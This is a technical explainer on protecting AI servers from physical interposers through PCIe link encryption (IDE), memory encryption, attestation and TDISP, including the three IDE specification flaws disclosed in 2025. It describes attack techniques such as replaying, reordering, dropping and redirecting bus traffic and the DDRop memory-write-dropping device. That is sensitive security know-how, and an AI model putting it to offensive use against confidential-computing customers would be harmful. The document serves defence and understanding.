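# Link and memory encryption as a defense against physical interposers in AI servers

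## What is a physical interposer, and what must encryption do to stop one?

A physical interposer is a small circuit placed on the wires between two chips, for instance between a processor and a memory module, so that everything they exchange passes through it. Depending on its design, it can record, change, drop or replay the signals. An attacker who installs one in an AI server gains access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its users' prompts and its answers. Chip designers also use "interposer" for something different, the layer that joins several small chips inside one package. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses the word in this second sense and proposes a way to detect tampering with that layer.

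The threat arises because many people run AI models on machines that somebody else owns, houses and repairs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites work from 2021 in which attackers with physical access to a GPU extracted an entire neural network from its unencrypted traffic. Chip makers have responded by encrypting both the links between chips and main memory. One goal stated in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is that interposers on such wires "cannot leak data or code". Leaks are only one risk, and link encryption protects against more of the risks than memory encryption does.

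### The wires inside an AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, is an AI server with eight GPUs that do most of the arithmetic, two general-purpose Intel processors, and 2 to 4 TB of main memory on plug-in modules. In servers of this type, four kinds of fast connection and a group of slow ones are relevant to interposers.

| Connection | What passes over it | Where an interposer could sit |
|---|---|---|
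| Processor to memory module | Whatever the processor does not hold in its caches | Between the module and its socket |
| Processor to GPU, usually over PCI Express (PCIe) | Weights, prompts, results, commands | At a slot, connector or cable |
| GPU to GPU, over NVIDIA's NVLink | Weights and partial results that the GPUs share | At the connectors or cabling between GPUs and switch chips |
| Processor to CXL device | The contents of extra memory, or data that a device caches | At a slot or cable (CXL runs over PCIe wiring) |
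| Management buses | Settings, firmware, power control, health data | At auxiliary chips and connectors on the boards |

The table omits the GPU's own working memory because its wires run inside the GPU package, where there is no socket for an interposer. Main memory, by contrast, comes in removable modules.

Newer machines rearrange these connections but don't remove them. According to Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform connects the processor and GPU over a version of NVLink at 1.8 TB per second. The processor still uses replaceable memory modules and offers PCIe and CXL, and switch chips carry GPU traffic across a whole rack at 3.6 TB per second for each GPU. Any encryption on these links has to keep up with those speeds.

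Management buses are slow and easy to overlook. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to switch the machine on and off, update firmware and read temperatures. The DGX B300 carries its controller on a replaceable module. Each memory module also has a management connection. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, a tiny chip on the module holds its digital data sheet, which the computer reads over a separate bus (I2C up to DDR4 memory, I3C from DDR5 on). An attacker who can falsify such settings may not need to tamper with the fast wires.

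### Passive and active interposers

A passive interposer only records traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that PCIe analyzers, which sit between host and device and log all the traffic, are common tools for debugging new chips. On the memory side, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an interposer under a memory module that copies the bus signals to an analyzer. The addresses were sent unencrypted and their pattern revealed information, so the attack did not depend on breaking the encryption.

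An active interposer can also alter, replay, reorder or drop messages, inject new ones, or redirect data meant for one memory address to another. Cadence, a maker of chip design tools, gives an example of reordering on PCIe and CXL. One chip writes data and then sets a flag to announce it. If the flag arrives before the data, the receiver reads the old data as if it were new. Cadence also warns of "rogue" retimers. Retimers are ordinary components that refresh the signal on long links, so a technician would expect to find a chip where a malicious one sat.

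Four of these moves, replaying, reordering, dropping and redirecting, work on encrypted data even without the key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that drops selected memory writes at the full speed of DDR5 memory (*DDRop*, 2026). Earlier DDR5 interposers were passive and bulky, and they forced the memory to run slower, which made them easier to notice. The new device requires one brief visit to the machine, perhaps by a data center technician, someone in the supply chain, or an official with a legal order. After that, the attacker works entirely from software, assuming they already control the server's system software.

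### Why attestation does not reveal an interposer

Encryption keys must be kept where the machine's owner cannot reach them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides such a place by using hardware to isolate some of a processor's work from the owner, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one server). In data centers, the TEE is often an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

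*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) draws the boundary of trust around the processor die. The cores, caches, memory controller and a small security processor that generates the keys lie inside it. Memory chips, the memory bus and PCIe devices lie outside, so the memory controller encrypts what the confidential virtual machine sends to its private memory. Despite this encryption, the paper's threat model assumes that whoever houses the machine will refrain from invasive physical attacks, including memory bus interposition.

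A remote customer cannot physically inspect the server, so they rely on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it started. On an AMD server, the security processor computes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report containing it. The signing key traces back to fuses that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates.

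An interposer changes nothing in that report because it has no identity of its own to present and runs no firmware that the boot process measures. The chips at both ends of the wire are genuine, run the expected software, and produce valid signatures. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a related gap: attestation proves that a machine is genuine but not which organization manages it, so an attacker can pass off a machine on a workbench as one in a guarded data center. In one of the DDRop attacks on Intel TDX, the attackers read a victim's memory and then restored what they had changed. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

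Chips can test for some signs of an interposer. Current AMD firmware checks at boot for aliasing, where two memory addresses refer to the same physical cells, and the attestation report records that the check ran. But an interposer that starts to interfere only after boot would pass this check. Some researchers try to detect the physical intrusion instead. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reviews methods that measure the electrical impedance of bus lines, or the way radio waves travel inside a running server, and notes that few studies have been published.

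Attestation does help set up encryption securely. The NVIDIA driver in a confidential virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared key that an eavesdropper cannot work out, even from a recording of the whole exchange. The GPU signs its part with its certified identity, so an interposer between them cannot substitute its own key.

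### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose a program in a confidential virtual machine stores a customer's $900 account balance in main memory, and an interposer sits between the processor and the memory module.

Without encryption, the interposer reads the 900 off the wires. *Confidentiality* means that an attacker who sees the encrypted data cannot learn the content. Any sound cipher provides this when the attacker sees a single encrypted value once.

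Next the attacker flips a few bits of the ciphertext (the encrypted data) on its way back to the processor. The attacker cannot choose the result, but the processor still decrypts the damaged block to some value, perhaps a balance of 61,204, and continues running. Encryption does not automatically provide *integrity*, which means that the receiver detects data the legitimate sender did not produce. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise note that tampering with encrypted traffic on a link has unpredictable results but can cause errors that nobody notices.

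Then the customer withdraws $850, and the program writes a new balance of 50. The interposer has kept the old ciphertext and returns it at the next read, where it decrypts to 900. An integrity check also passes, because the processor did produce that ciphertext, only earlier. This is a *replay*, in which the attacker records valid encrypted data and presents it again later. Catching it requires *freshness*, which means that the receiver detects old data presented as current, even if it was once valid. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Their own attack reaches the same result more directly, by keeping the write of 50 from arriving so that the 900 stays in memory.

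The literature does not always distinguish integrity from freshness. Intel's (2023) guide for makers of devices that work with TDX lists replay protection under integrity. Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP detects a hypervisor that replays old data, while De Meulemeester and colleagues say that SEV-SNP offers no freshness. Both statements are correct because they concern different attackers. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and checks it when software accesses a page, so a hypervisor cannot write old contents back. An interposer can still replay old data because it sits on the wires between the processor and memory, where that check does not apply.

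### Deterministic encryption, randomised encryption and authentication tags

Confidentiality also weakens when the attacker can look more than once. Most server memory encryption is *deterministic*: the same content, key and address always give the same ciphertext. Write P for the content, K for the key and A for the address, and the ciphertext is

C = E(K, A, P).

Because the encryption depends on the memory address, a balance of 900 encrypts to different ciphertexts at different addresses, but to the same ciphertext each time it is written to the same address. If the balance goes from 900 to 50 and back to 900, the interposer captures the first ciphertext again. When only a few values are likely, an attacker can also build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes researchers who used a passive interposer to match ciphertexts to plaintexts in this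 way.

Wilke showed that even an attacker with only software access to an SEV-SNP system can learn about the content of encrypted memory by watching ciphertexts for changes. AMD has since added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it works in the memory controller, so it doesn't stop a device that taps the bus beyond it.

*Randomised* encryption removes the pattern by mixing in a number N that never repeats under the same key:

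C = E(K, N, P).

When each write uses a new number, the value 900 encrypts to a different ciphertext every time. The number need not be random or secret, so a counter is enough. AES-GCM, the mode that NVIDIA's GPUs use for traffic in and out, takes a 96-bit number for each message. A number must never repeat under the same key, because encrypting two different messages with the same pair can compromise the protection of both. The two ends must therefore change the key before the numbers run out.

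AES-GCM also produces an *authentication tag*, a short keyed checksum that shows whether data was altered. The sender computes the tag from the ciphertext, the key and N, and sends it with the ciphertext. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can do little better than guess, and a guess at a t-bit tag has a 1 in 2^t chance of succeeding. The tag therefore provides integrity, but it provides freshness only if the receiver knows which N to expect, and links and memory differ in this respect.

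### Why freshness is cheap on a link and expensive in memory

A link delivers messages in order, so each end can keep its own count. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the receiver decrypts with the number from its own counter and disregards any number that arrives with the message. If the receiver expects message 57 and the interposer replays message 41, the receiver checks it against 57 and the tag check fails. Message 58 also fails if the interposer has dropped 57 or let 58 overtake it. PCIe allows some kinds of traffic to pass others, so it needs a separate counter for each kind, but it needs only a few counters for any amount of data.

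The principle is sound, but a specification can get the details wrong. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists three flaws in the PCIe link encryption standard that could, under certain conditions, make a receiver accept stale or incorrect data.

Memory reads follow no such order. A program may read a block a microsecond after writing it, a week later, or never, and it may read a billion other blocks in between. An ordinary memory module also holds no key and keeps no count to match the processor's. It returns whatever its cells contain. To recognise a stale block, the processor would need a record of the latest version of every block.

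A DGX B300 with 4 TB of memory would need more than 60 billion records, one for each 64-byte block (the usual unit of transfer). At eight bytes each, they would fill about half a terabyte, while NVIDIA's Vera processor has 162 MB of shared cache on the chip. The records would have to go into main memory, where the interposer can roll them back together with the data. A tag beside each block fails for the same reason, since the attacker can replay the old tag with the old block.

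A known solution is the integrity tree, which keeps only one small root value on the processor and checks everything else against it, but it slows the system and takes up space. Intel's older SGX for consumer processors varied the encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack. Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons.

No encryption stops an interposer from cutting the connection. Asad and colleagues observe that nobody can enforce availability against an adversary who controls the power switch. Intel's device guide does not require protection against denial of service, and NVIDIA puts such attacks out of scope. But freshness affects whether dropped data is detected. If an interposer drops a message on a link with counters, the next tag fails and the receiver reports an error. Dropping a write to memory that lacks freshness causes no error, and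 the bank's program keeps paying out from a balance of 900.

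## How does PCIe link encryption work, and does it stop an interposer?

For most of its history, PCI Express (PCIe) carried all traffic between a processor and its GPUs, network cards and storage drives unencrypted. *Hermes Attack* (2020) recovered neural networks from this traffic that were as accurate as the originals. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, has since defined an optional protection called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). It was first an addition to PCIe 5.0 and became part of version 6.0, according to the documentation of *tee io validator*, a tool for testing devices that support IDE.

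On a working IDE link, a passive interposer cannot read the contents of packets, and an active one that tampers with them breaks the connection. Either can still measure how much data moves and when. The flaws that PCI-SIG disclosed in December 2025 weaken the protection against tampering.

### One packet, from sender to receiver

When the processor writes part of a user's prompt into the GPU's memory, PCIe handles the write in three layers. The transaction layer builds a packet, the data link layer adds error detection and resends damaged packets, and the physical layer puts the bits on the wires. The packet's header contains the request type, destination address and data length, and its payload contains that part of the prompt. In the format *Hermes Attack* describes, the header is 16 bytes and the payload is at most 512 bytes.

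IDE works between the transaction layer and the data link layer. It first puts a short prefix in front of the packet. According to Goncalves's *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)* (2023), the prefix identifies the encrypted stream the packet belongs to and includes a "K bit" that indicates which of two sets of keys to use. IDE then encrypts the payload with AES-GCM and computes an authentication tag over the whole packet, including the header.

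AES-GCM combines two operations, which *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes separately. The first, counter mode, turns the key K and a number N into a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream S, and combines it with the payload P. The second computes the tag T from the header H and the resulting ciphertext C:

C = P ⊕ S(K, N)

T = MAC(K, N, H, C)

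The symbol ⊕ means that each payload bit flips if the corresponding keystream bit is 1. The receiver generates the same keystream and flips the same bits back.

N is the *initialisation vector*, and it comes from a counter. *IDE_KM*, published by the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, lists the fields that set up a stream as a 256-bit key and a 64-bit starting value. Since AES-GCM normally takes a 96-bit number, a 64-bit count leaves 32 bits that need not change from packet to packet. At a billion packets per second, the 64-bit count would take more than 500 years to repeat.

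If a sender used the same key and the same N for two payloads, both would be encrypted with the same keystream, and an eavesdropper could cancel it out by combining the two ciphertexts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that even one reuse could let an attacker infer the secret key. It also notes that the keystream in counter mode does not depend on the data, so hardware can compute it in advance and the encryption itself adds almost no delay. Hardware cannot finish computing the tag until it has the ciphertext.

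The receiver checks the tag using N from its own counter. If the tag is correct, the receiver decrypts the payload and passes the packet up to its transaction layer. Electrical noise rarely causes the tag check to fail, because the data link layer detects damaged packets first and requests new copies. An interposer can easily get past the data link layer's check, because the checksum doesn't depend on a secret.

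In the simplest arrangement, every packet carries its own tag. PCIe also allows several packets to share one tag, which Cadence says saves bandwidth.

### Why one stream needs several counters

PCIe distinguishes requests that need a response from requests that do not. A memory write is normally a *posted request*, which the sender transmits without waiting for a response. A memory read is a *non-posted request*, and the packet that returns the data is a *completion*.

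Because some kinds of packets can overtake others, IDE divides each stream into three *sub-streams*, for posted requests, non-posted requests and completions, each with its own count. Intel's TDX Connect lets confidential virtual machines use PCIe devices directly. Its architecture specification also gives each sub-stream separate keys for sending and receiving, so one stream uses six keys at a time. Intel (2025) specifies 256-bit random keys.

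Counting posted requests and completions separately could let an interposer delay one type without making the other's count wrong. Suppose a GPU writes a result to main memory, then responds to a status check from the processor by confirming that it has finished. PCIe's ordering rules require the result, a posted request, to arrive before the confirmation, a completion. An interposer could hold back the result and let the confirmation through, and the completion count would still be correct. The processor would then read the old contents of memory instead of the result.

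To close this gap, IDE also counts posted requests across sub-streams. A patent on the technique, *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect*, describes packets that carry a count of the posted requests the sender has sent since its last non-posted request or completion. If the GPU's answer carries a count of one write but the processor has received none, something went wrong in transit. Cadence recommends that chip designers test these counters specifically.

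### Link streams, selective streams and switches

Servers with many devices often have PCIe switches between the devices and the processor, so a packet may cross several links. IDE offers two ways to protect the packet.

A *link stream* covers everything that passes between two directly connected ports, such as a GPU and a switch. The switch holds the keys for that link. It decrypts each packet, routes it and encrypts it again if the next link is encrypted. An interposer on the wires can capture only ciphertext, but a malicious or compromised switch can read all the traffic it forwards.

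A *selective stream* runs from one end of the route to the other. A switch that supports this kind of forwarding can pass the packets along without holding any key. It can't read the payload, and if it changes the header, the tag check at the destination fails. An attacker therefore gains nothing by moving an interposer to the other side of the switch. For this reason, TDX Connect uses only selective streams, so customers don't have to trust switches or other PCIe routing hardware. According to Goncalves, a port can have up to 8 link streams and 256 selective streams.

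A link can still carry unencrypted packets after a stream is set up. According to Intel's device guide, a sender first looks for a selective stream assigned to the packet's address or destination device, then for a default selective stream, then for a link stream. If it finds none, it sends the packet unencrypted. Selective streams also exclude some older packet types and certain configuration requests.

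An interposer could therefore try to change a device's settings through an unencrypted configuration packet. The guide requires the device to detect changes that could weaken a stream and to stop treating that stream as secure. TDISP, a separate protocol for checking, locking and accepting devices, governs which unencrypted packets a device should refuse once a confidential virtual machine is using it.

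### How the two ends get their keys

Keys have to reach both ends over the same wires that the interposer is watching. The host first opens a protected session with the device through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing keys with them. On a TDX Connect system, the steps are as follows:

1. The host and the device agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
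2. The device sends a chain of certificates that leads back to its manufacturer.
3. They carry out a key exchange, which the device signs with its certified identity.
4. The device sends signed measurements of its firmware.

The untrusted hypervisor relays the messages through a mailbox on the device. After the key exchange, it relays only ciphertext.

The keys for the link travel inside this session, in a second protocol called IDE_KM (key management). Trusted software on the processor generates random keys, loads them into the hardware of its own port and sends copies to the device. Further messages tell the device to start using them. The stream becomes secure only when both ports have the keys and matching settings. The Linux kernel mailing list's patch discussion *PCI/IDE* (2025) treats setting up the keys and configuring the ports as separate jobs. The Linux code under review in July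 2025 handled the port settings and left the keys for later.

IDE keeps two sets of keys so that it can replace them without stopping traffic. While packets use one set, the processor loads new keys for all three sub-streams into the other and waits for authenticated replies from the device. It then switches to the new set, and the K bit in each packet's prefix changes to identify it. The old set becomes invalid, so neither end can return to it without loading new keys.

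The stream must also leave its secure state after a failed tag check, a counter overflow or a reset of the function that manages IDE.

### Replaying, altering, injecting and dropping packets

Let an interposer record packet *n*, a write that places one user's prompt in a GPU buffer, and send it again 800 packets later in the same sub-stream. The packet is genuine and still carries the tag

T = MAC(K, n, H, C).

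The receiver has moved on, so it computes

T′ = MAC(K, n + 800, H, C).

The two almost certainly differ, so the receiver rejects the packet and the stream becomes insecure. Waiting for the counter to repeat does not help, because the sender must change keys before then. Sending the packet into a different sub-stream or back in the opposite direction also fails, because each uses a different key.

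If IDE only encrypted packets, an interposer could easily alter them. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted payload, so an attacker who knew that a payload contained the number 0 could turn it into a 1 without learning the key. The tag prevents this, because any change to the ciphertext changes the expected tag. It also protects the header, which stays readable. If an interposer redirects the prompt to a different address, the receiver computes the tag over the new address and finds a mismatch.

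An interposer that *injects* a packet can copy a plausible header and prefix, but it lacks the key needed to compute the tag. It can only guess the tag, and the first wrong guess takes the stream out of its secure state, so the attacker can't keep guessing unnoticed.

Dropped packets are slightly harder to detect. The receiver notices a missing packet when the next one in the same sub-stream arrives, but if the interposer drops the last write in a burst, no later write may follow. The receiver can still detect the loss from the count of posted requests in the next read or completion from the same sender. If the interposer drops all traffic, the receiver has no packet to check. A processor waiting for an answer eventually times out, but a device waiting for commands may remain idle.

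Intel's device guide notes that an attacker in the middle can block or delay the receiver's error messages, so the protocol does not depend on their delivery. The only sign of an attack inside the confidential virtual machine may be that its GPU has stopped responding.

For a hospital or bank that rents a server, this is still far better than a wrong answer that looks right. CXL uses PCIe IDE for part of its traffic. The CXL Consortium (2021) lists interposers that snoop, modify, inject or replay data among the threats that encryption should counter, and places denial of service out of scope.

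### What an interposer can still see

IDE encrypts the payload but leaves the header readable because switches need it to route packets. A passive interposer can therefore record each packet's address, type, length and timing. Counter mode does not hide the length because the ciphertext is exactly as long as the payload.

An observer can learn a lot about an AI workload from these details. They could estimate a model's size by adding up payload lengths while the server loads it. Bursts of traffic may show when requests arrive, how long the prompts are and how quickly the system produces answers. The addresses may show which buffers the software reuses.

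*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) examines the same problem on computer networks, where observers have long identified websites from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. The paper attributes the leak to efficient communication, not weak encryption. It doesn't measure how much an observer could learn from a PCIe link, where packets are smaller and far more frequent. But its reasoning also applies there, because a system that sends only as much data as it needs, when it needs to, reveals its activity through its traffic.

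PCIe 6.0 adds an optional feature, *partial header encryption*, that encrypts part of the header in memory requests. According to Intel's guide, it reduces exposure to side-channel attacks but leaves the information needed for routing unencrypted. Both ends must support and enable the feature, and it does not hide packet timing.

Harriman's patent application, *STREAM ROUTING AND IDE ENHANCEMENTS FOR PCIE*, suggests that switches could route packets by the stream number in the IDE prefix. The switches would then need less of the header, so the sender could encrypt more of it. Hiding traffic volume and timing would require a different measure, such as sending dummy packets at a constant rate, which would use bandwidth that AI servers need for real data.

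### Three flaws in the rules

On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG and the CERT Coordination Center disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification that four Intel employees had found. The flaws are in the rules for ordering packets, matching replies to requests and clearing out old traffic, so even a chip that follows the specification may be vulnerable. They do not break AES-GCM or reveal its keys.

The PCIe specification omitted a check at the receiving port, so the counters can fail to expose packets that overtake others against the ordering rules (CVE-2025-9612). Cybersecurity Help's *Improper validation of integrity check value in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification* reports that an attacker in the middle can reorder protected packets without being detected. The receiver could then use stale data.

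**Completion timeout redirection (CVE-2025-9613)** exploits the label that each read request carries so that the sender can match the answer to it. (PCIe calls this label a "tag", but it is unrelated to the authentication tag.) Suppose the processor reads from a device for customer A with label 7, and an interposer delays the answer until the request times out. The processor then reuses label 7 for a request for customer B. When the old answer arrives, the processor may accept it as the answer to B's request.

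Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* explains the same sequence in terms of a stale completion, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that the data can reach the wrong security context. The counters offer little help if the interposer also holds back every completion behind the delayed one, because they verify the order of packets but not their timing. The stale completion then arrives in order and passes the tag check.

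In **delayed posted redirection (CVE-2025-9614)**, a write from one customer's session can take effect in the session of the next customer to use the device. The sender of a write does not wait to learn whether it arrived, so the write may still be in transit when the host reassigns the device. It can then take effect in the new session if the host has neither cleared the stream completely nor changed its keys. TDX Connect shares one stream among all the virtual machines that use a device, so reassigning the device does not automatically change the keys. Complete re-keying would make the late write fail its tag check.

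### How serious the flaws are, and who has fixed them

Intel and AMD both rate the flaws low in severity, at 1.8 out of 10 on the current version of the common scoring scale. Intel also scores them 3.0 on the previous version. On that version, *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the reordering flaw at 5.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) lists the timeout flaw at 6.5.

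The low scores partly reflect how much access an attacker needs. That makes sense for an ordinary server, where someone who controls the system software or the wires can already do nearly anything, but confidential computing exists to protect customers from that person. PCI-SIG acknowledged, in a statement that The Hacker News reported, that the flaws could let an adversary breach the isolation between trusted execution environments. However, the advisories describe weaknesses that engineers found by studying the rules, not attacks on working servers.

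Intel lists its Xeon 6 server processors with P-cores and a related line for network equipment as affected by the flaws. AMD says its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be. In the CERT Coordination Center's vendor list, NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight report that the flaws do not affect them. The list gives the status of the other 19 of its 25 organisations as "unknown". These include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and CoreWeave, which all run large numbers of AI servers.

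PCI-SIG issued an erratum to PCIe 6.0 with instructions for manufacturers on handling the flaws. It also drafted a change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" that adds protection against reordering. PCI-SIG plans to include this change in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and makers of PCIe 5.0 equipment can adopt it too. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), the official record of the reordering flaw, lists versions of the specification before 7.1 as affected.

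Progress in products is harder to establish. Intel's security advisory (2025) refers customers to separate guidance for each flaw. For delayed writes, it also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, which Intel expected to deliver with version 2.1 of its TDX software module. Intel thus disclosed the flaws before releasing TDX Connect for production use, which limited the number of customers at risk. Earlier in 2025, Intel had said operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later that year.

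AMD promised to update its bulletin when PCI-SIG provided more information. In June 2026 the bulletin still listed only its first version, with no fix. The CERT Coordination Center had not revised its note by May 2026, so most of the "unknown" entries had gone unchanged for five months. Some manufacturers may have corrected their products without announcing it, but customers cannot tell from these notices.

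The customer's software cannot easily check whether the hardware follows the corrected rules, because IDE works below the operating system, which may not notice when a port accepts a stale packet. Operators therefore depend on firmware from their suppliers, and they need to ask for each server model whether the processor, switches and endpoint devices all follow those rules.

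## What does TDISP add to an encrypted PCIe link?

PCIe link encryption protects the traffic between two ports, but not from whoever controls those ports. In a rented server that is normally the hypervisor, which a customer with a confidential virtual machine does not trust. The hypervisor could attack the customer in several ways while every packet still carried a valid authentication tag. If it chose the encryption keys, it could give them to an interposer. Even without the keys, it could move the GPU's registers to other addresses, so that data meant for the GPU, such as a hospital's patient records, goes to a different device. It could also edit the tables that determine where in main memory the GPU writes its results.

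TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, takes these powers away from the hypervisor. The confidential virtual machine can inspect a device while the device's settings are frozen, then decide whether to let it use the virtual machine's private memory. Without TDISP, Intel and AMD processors treat every PCIe device as untrusted, and the virtual machine must copy data through a shared buffer.

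### Two security managers and a messenger

TDISP needs a trusted component at each end of the link. The host's security manager protects the virtual machine's memory, sets the keys for the link and sends commands to the device. The device's security manager carries out those commands, reports the settings and keeps customers' data separate.

A virtual machine receives a *device interface*, which may be a whole GPU or one of several virtual devices that the GPU presents. A virtual machine can use several interfaces, but each interface can serve only one virtual machine at a time.

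The hypervisor still decides which device goes to which customer, and it can take a device away at any time. It also relays messages between the two managers, but the SPDM session lets it only delay or discard them.

### How a virtual machine accepts a device

Intel's specification for TDX Connect describes the process in detail. For a hospital that wants to use a GPU, it runs roughly as follows:

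1. At the hypervisor's request, the host's security manager authenticates the GPU and sets the link keys. This happens once per physical device.
2. The hypervisor configures an interface, and the host's security manager tells the GPU to lock it.
3. The hospital's virtual machine receives the GPU's certificates, firmware measurements and interface report.
4. The virtual machine checks them and accepts or rejects the device.
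5. If it accepts, the host's security manager tells the GPU to start.

The hypervisor delivers the evidence in step 3, so the virtual machine has to check that nothing changed on the way. The TDX module, Intel's trusted software on the processor, keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the original documents. The virtual machine computes the fingerprints of the copies it received, and the module compares them with its own.

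The interface report lists the address ranges of the device's registers and their security attributes. A genuine GPU with sound firmware is still unsafe if the hypervisor maps those registers incorrectly. For example, the ranges may be out of order, have gaps between them, or lead to a different device (AMD, 2023).

The customer sets the policy for accepting the GPU. A careful policy requires a certificate chain that leads to a known manufacturer and firmware measurements that match the manufacturer's published values. The virtual machine can also delegate the decision to a remote service. Until the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the hypervisor's mappings between the GPU and private memory remain "pending" and have no effect.

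### The four states of an interface

| State | Settings | Access to the virtual machine's data |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The hypervisor can change them freely | None |
| Locked | Changes that affect security are blocked or cause an error | None yet, while the virtual machine inspects the device |
| Run | As in the locked state | The device can use the private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it |
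| Error | The interface must return to unlocked before reuse | The device stops access and must not expose data it still holds |

A locked or running interface enters the error state if someone changes a protected setting, such as its register addresses. It also enters this state if it is reset, the SPDM session ends, or the device cannot repair corrupted data. Manufacturers can add other triggers.

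An interface also enters the error state when the encrypted stream it depends on becomes insecure, such as after a failed tag check. Interfaces on one device normally share a stream, so a single altered packet could interrupt several customers at once.

Since an attacker on the link could block any alarm, Intel's guide for device makers requires the device to stop working immediately. A virtual machine that reads a register on a stopped device usually gets a value of all ones, so the guide recommends designing registers so that software can recognise that value as an error. The virtual machine can then query the interface's state to confirm the error.

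To recover, the host's security manager sends a stop request, and the device erases the customer's data before it returns to the unlocked state. The virtual machine should check that this has happened before it reuses the memory, because a device that is still attached may be able to read whatever the virtual machine puts there next.

The stop request also makes the device finish or discard its outstanding packets. This clears the device's own queues but does not remove a write that an interposer is holding back on the link, as in the delayed-write flaw PCI-SIG disclosed in 2025.

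### How a trusted packet reaches private memory

A valid authentication tag proves that a packet came from the port at the other end of the stream, but not that it belongs to a confidential virtual machine, because the same stream can also carry traffic for ordinary ones. IDE therefore puts a *T bit* in the packet's prefix to mark traffic from a trusted execution environment. The authentication tag covers this bit, so an interposer cannot set it without being detected.

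The GPU accepts a write from the hospital's virtual machine to a protected register only if the interface is in the run state, the packet arrives on the correct encrypted stream with its T bit set, and the address falls in the range assigned to that stream. It rejects a write from the hypervisor to the same register.

When the GPU has a result, it can write it directly into the virtual machine's private memory:

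1. The GPU sends an encrypted packet with the T bit set.
2. The processor's PCIe port checks the tag, decrypts the packet and passes it on with the T bit.
3. The IOMMU, the unit that translates and checks the addresses that devices use, looks up the destination in a protected set of tables.
4. The memory controller encrypts the result again with the virtual machine's memory key and stores it.

On an Intel processor, only the TDX module can change the protected tables. These tables point to the same page tables that control the virtual machine's memory accesses, so the hypervisor can't give the GPU a different view of memory. A packet without the T bit goes through the hypervisor's tables, which give no access to private memory.

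The T bit identifies a packet's origin, but, as Intel's guide acknowledges, no corresponding bit shows whether the destination is private or shared memory. A device that keeps both kinds of data in one cache therefore has to label each entry itself.

### Intel, AMD and Arm

The three main processor designs use the same protocol with the device and differ mostly in which component acts as the host's security manager. Intel's TDX Connect uses the TDX module, together with extensions to the processor's PCIe hardware. AMD's SEV-TIO uses the AMD Secure Processor, which also generates the memory keys. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture uses the Realm Management Monitor, trusted firmware that manages Arm's confidential virtual machines, or "realms".

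AMD's IOMMU looks up each device in a Secure Device Table, which the hypervisor cannot write to. The table identifies the virtual machine that owns the device's interface, and the IOMMU then checks the device's memory accesses as if that virtual machine had made them. Arm's equivalent of the IOMMU is the System Memory Management Unit.

Intel and AMD also handle outdated address translations differently. An IOMMU caches translations for speed, and a device could use an outdated one to reach memory that the virtual machine has since given up. AMD requires the virtual machine to have a direct connection to the IOMMU, so the virtual machine can clear the cache without the hypervisor. On Intel systems, the hypervisor requests the clearing, but the TDX module does not release the memory until the hardware has finished.

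These differences matter little against an interposer on the wires to a plug-in GPU, because the same IDE encryption protects the link in all three designs.

### What worked in 2026

Processors that support TDISP arrived before the software needed to use it. Intel lists TDX Connect as a capability of its Xeon 6 processors, and AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors support SEV-TIO.

Linux gained PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released on 8 February 2026. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) presents the feature as a way for devices to encrypt their communication with confidential virtual machines, but the developers' own plan is more modest. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases:

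1. Encrypt the link, on the host only.
2. Lock and accept interfaces, with the interface report.
3. Enable protected register access and direct access to private memory.
4. Give the virtual machine the device's certificates and measurements.

Linux 6.19 added the first phase's link encryption. The merge request, *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, says the code "may protect against interposer attacks" that capture unencrypted traffic, and leaves the full TDISP process for later. Kardashevskiy's February 2026 patches were AMD's code for the second phase.

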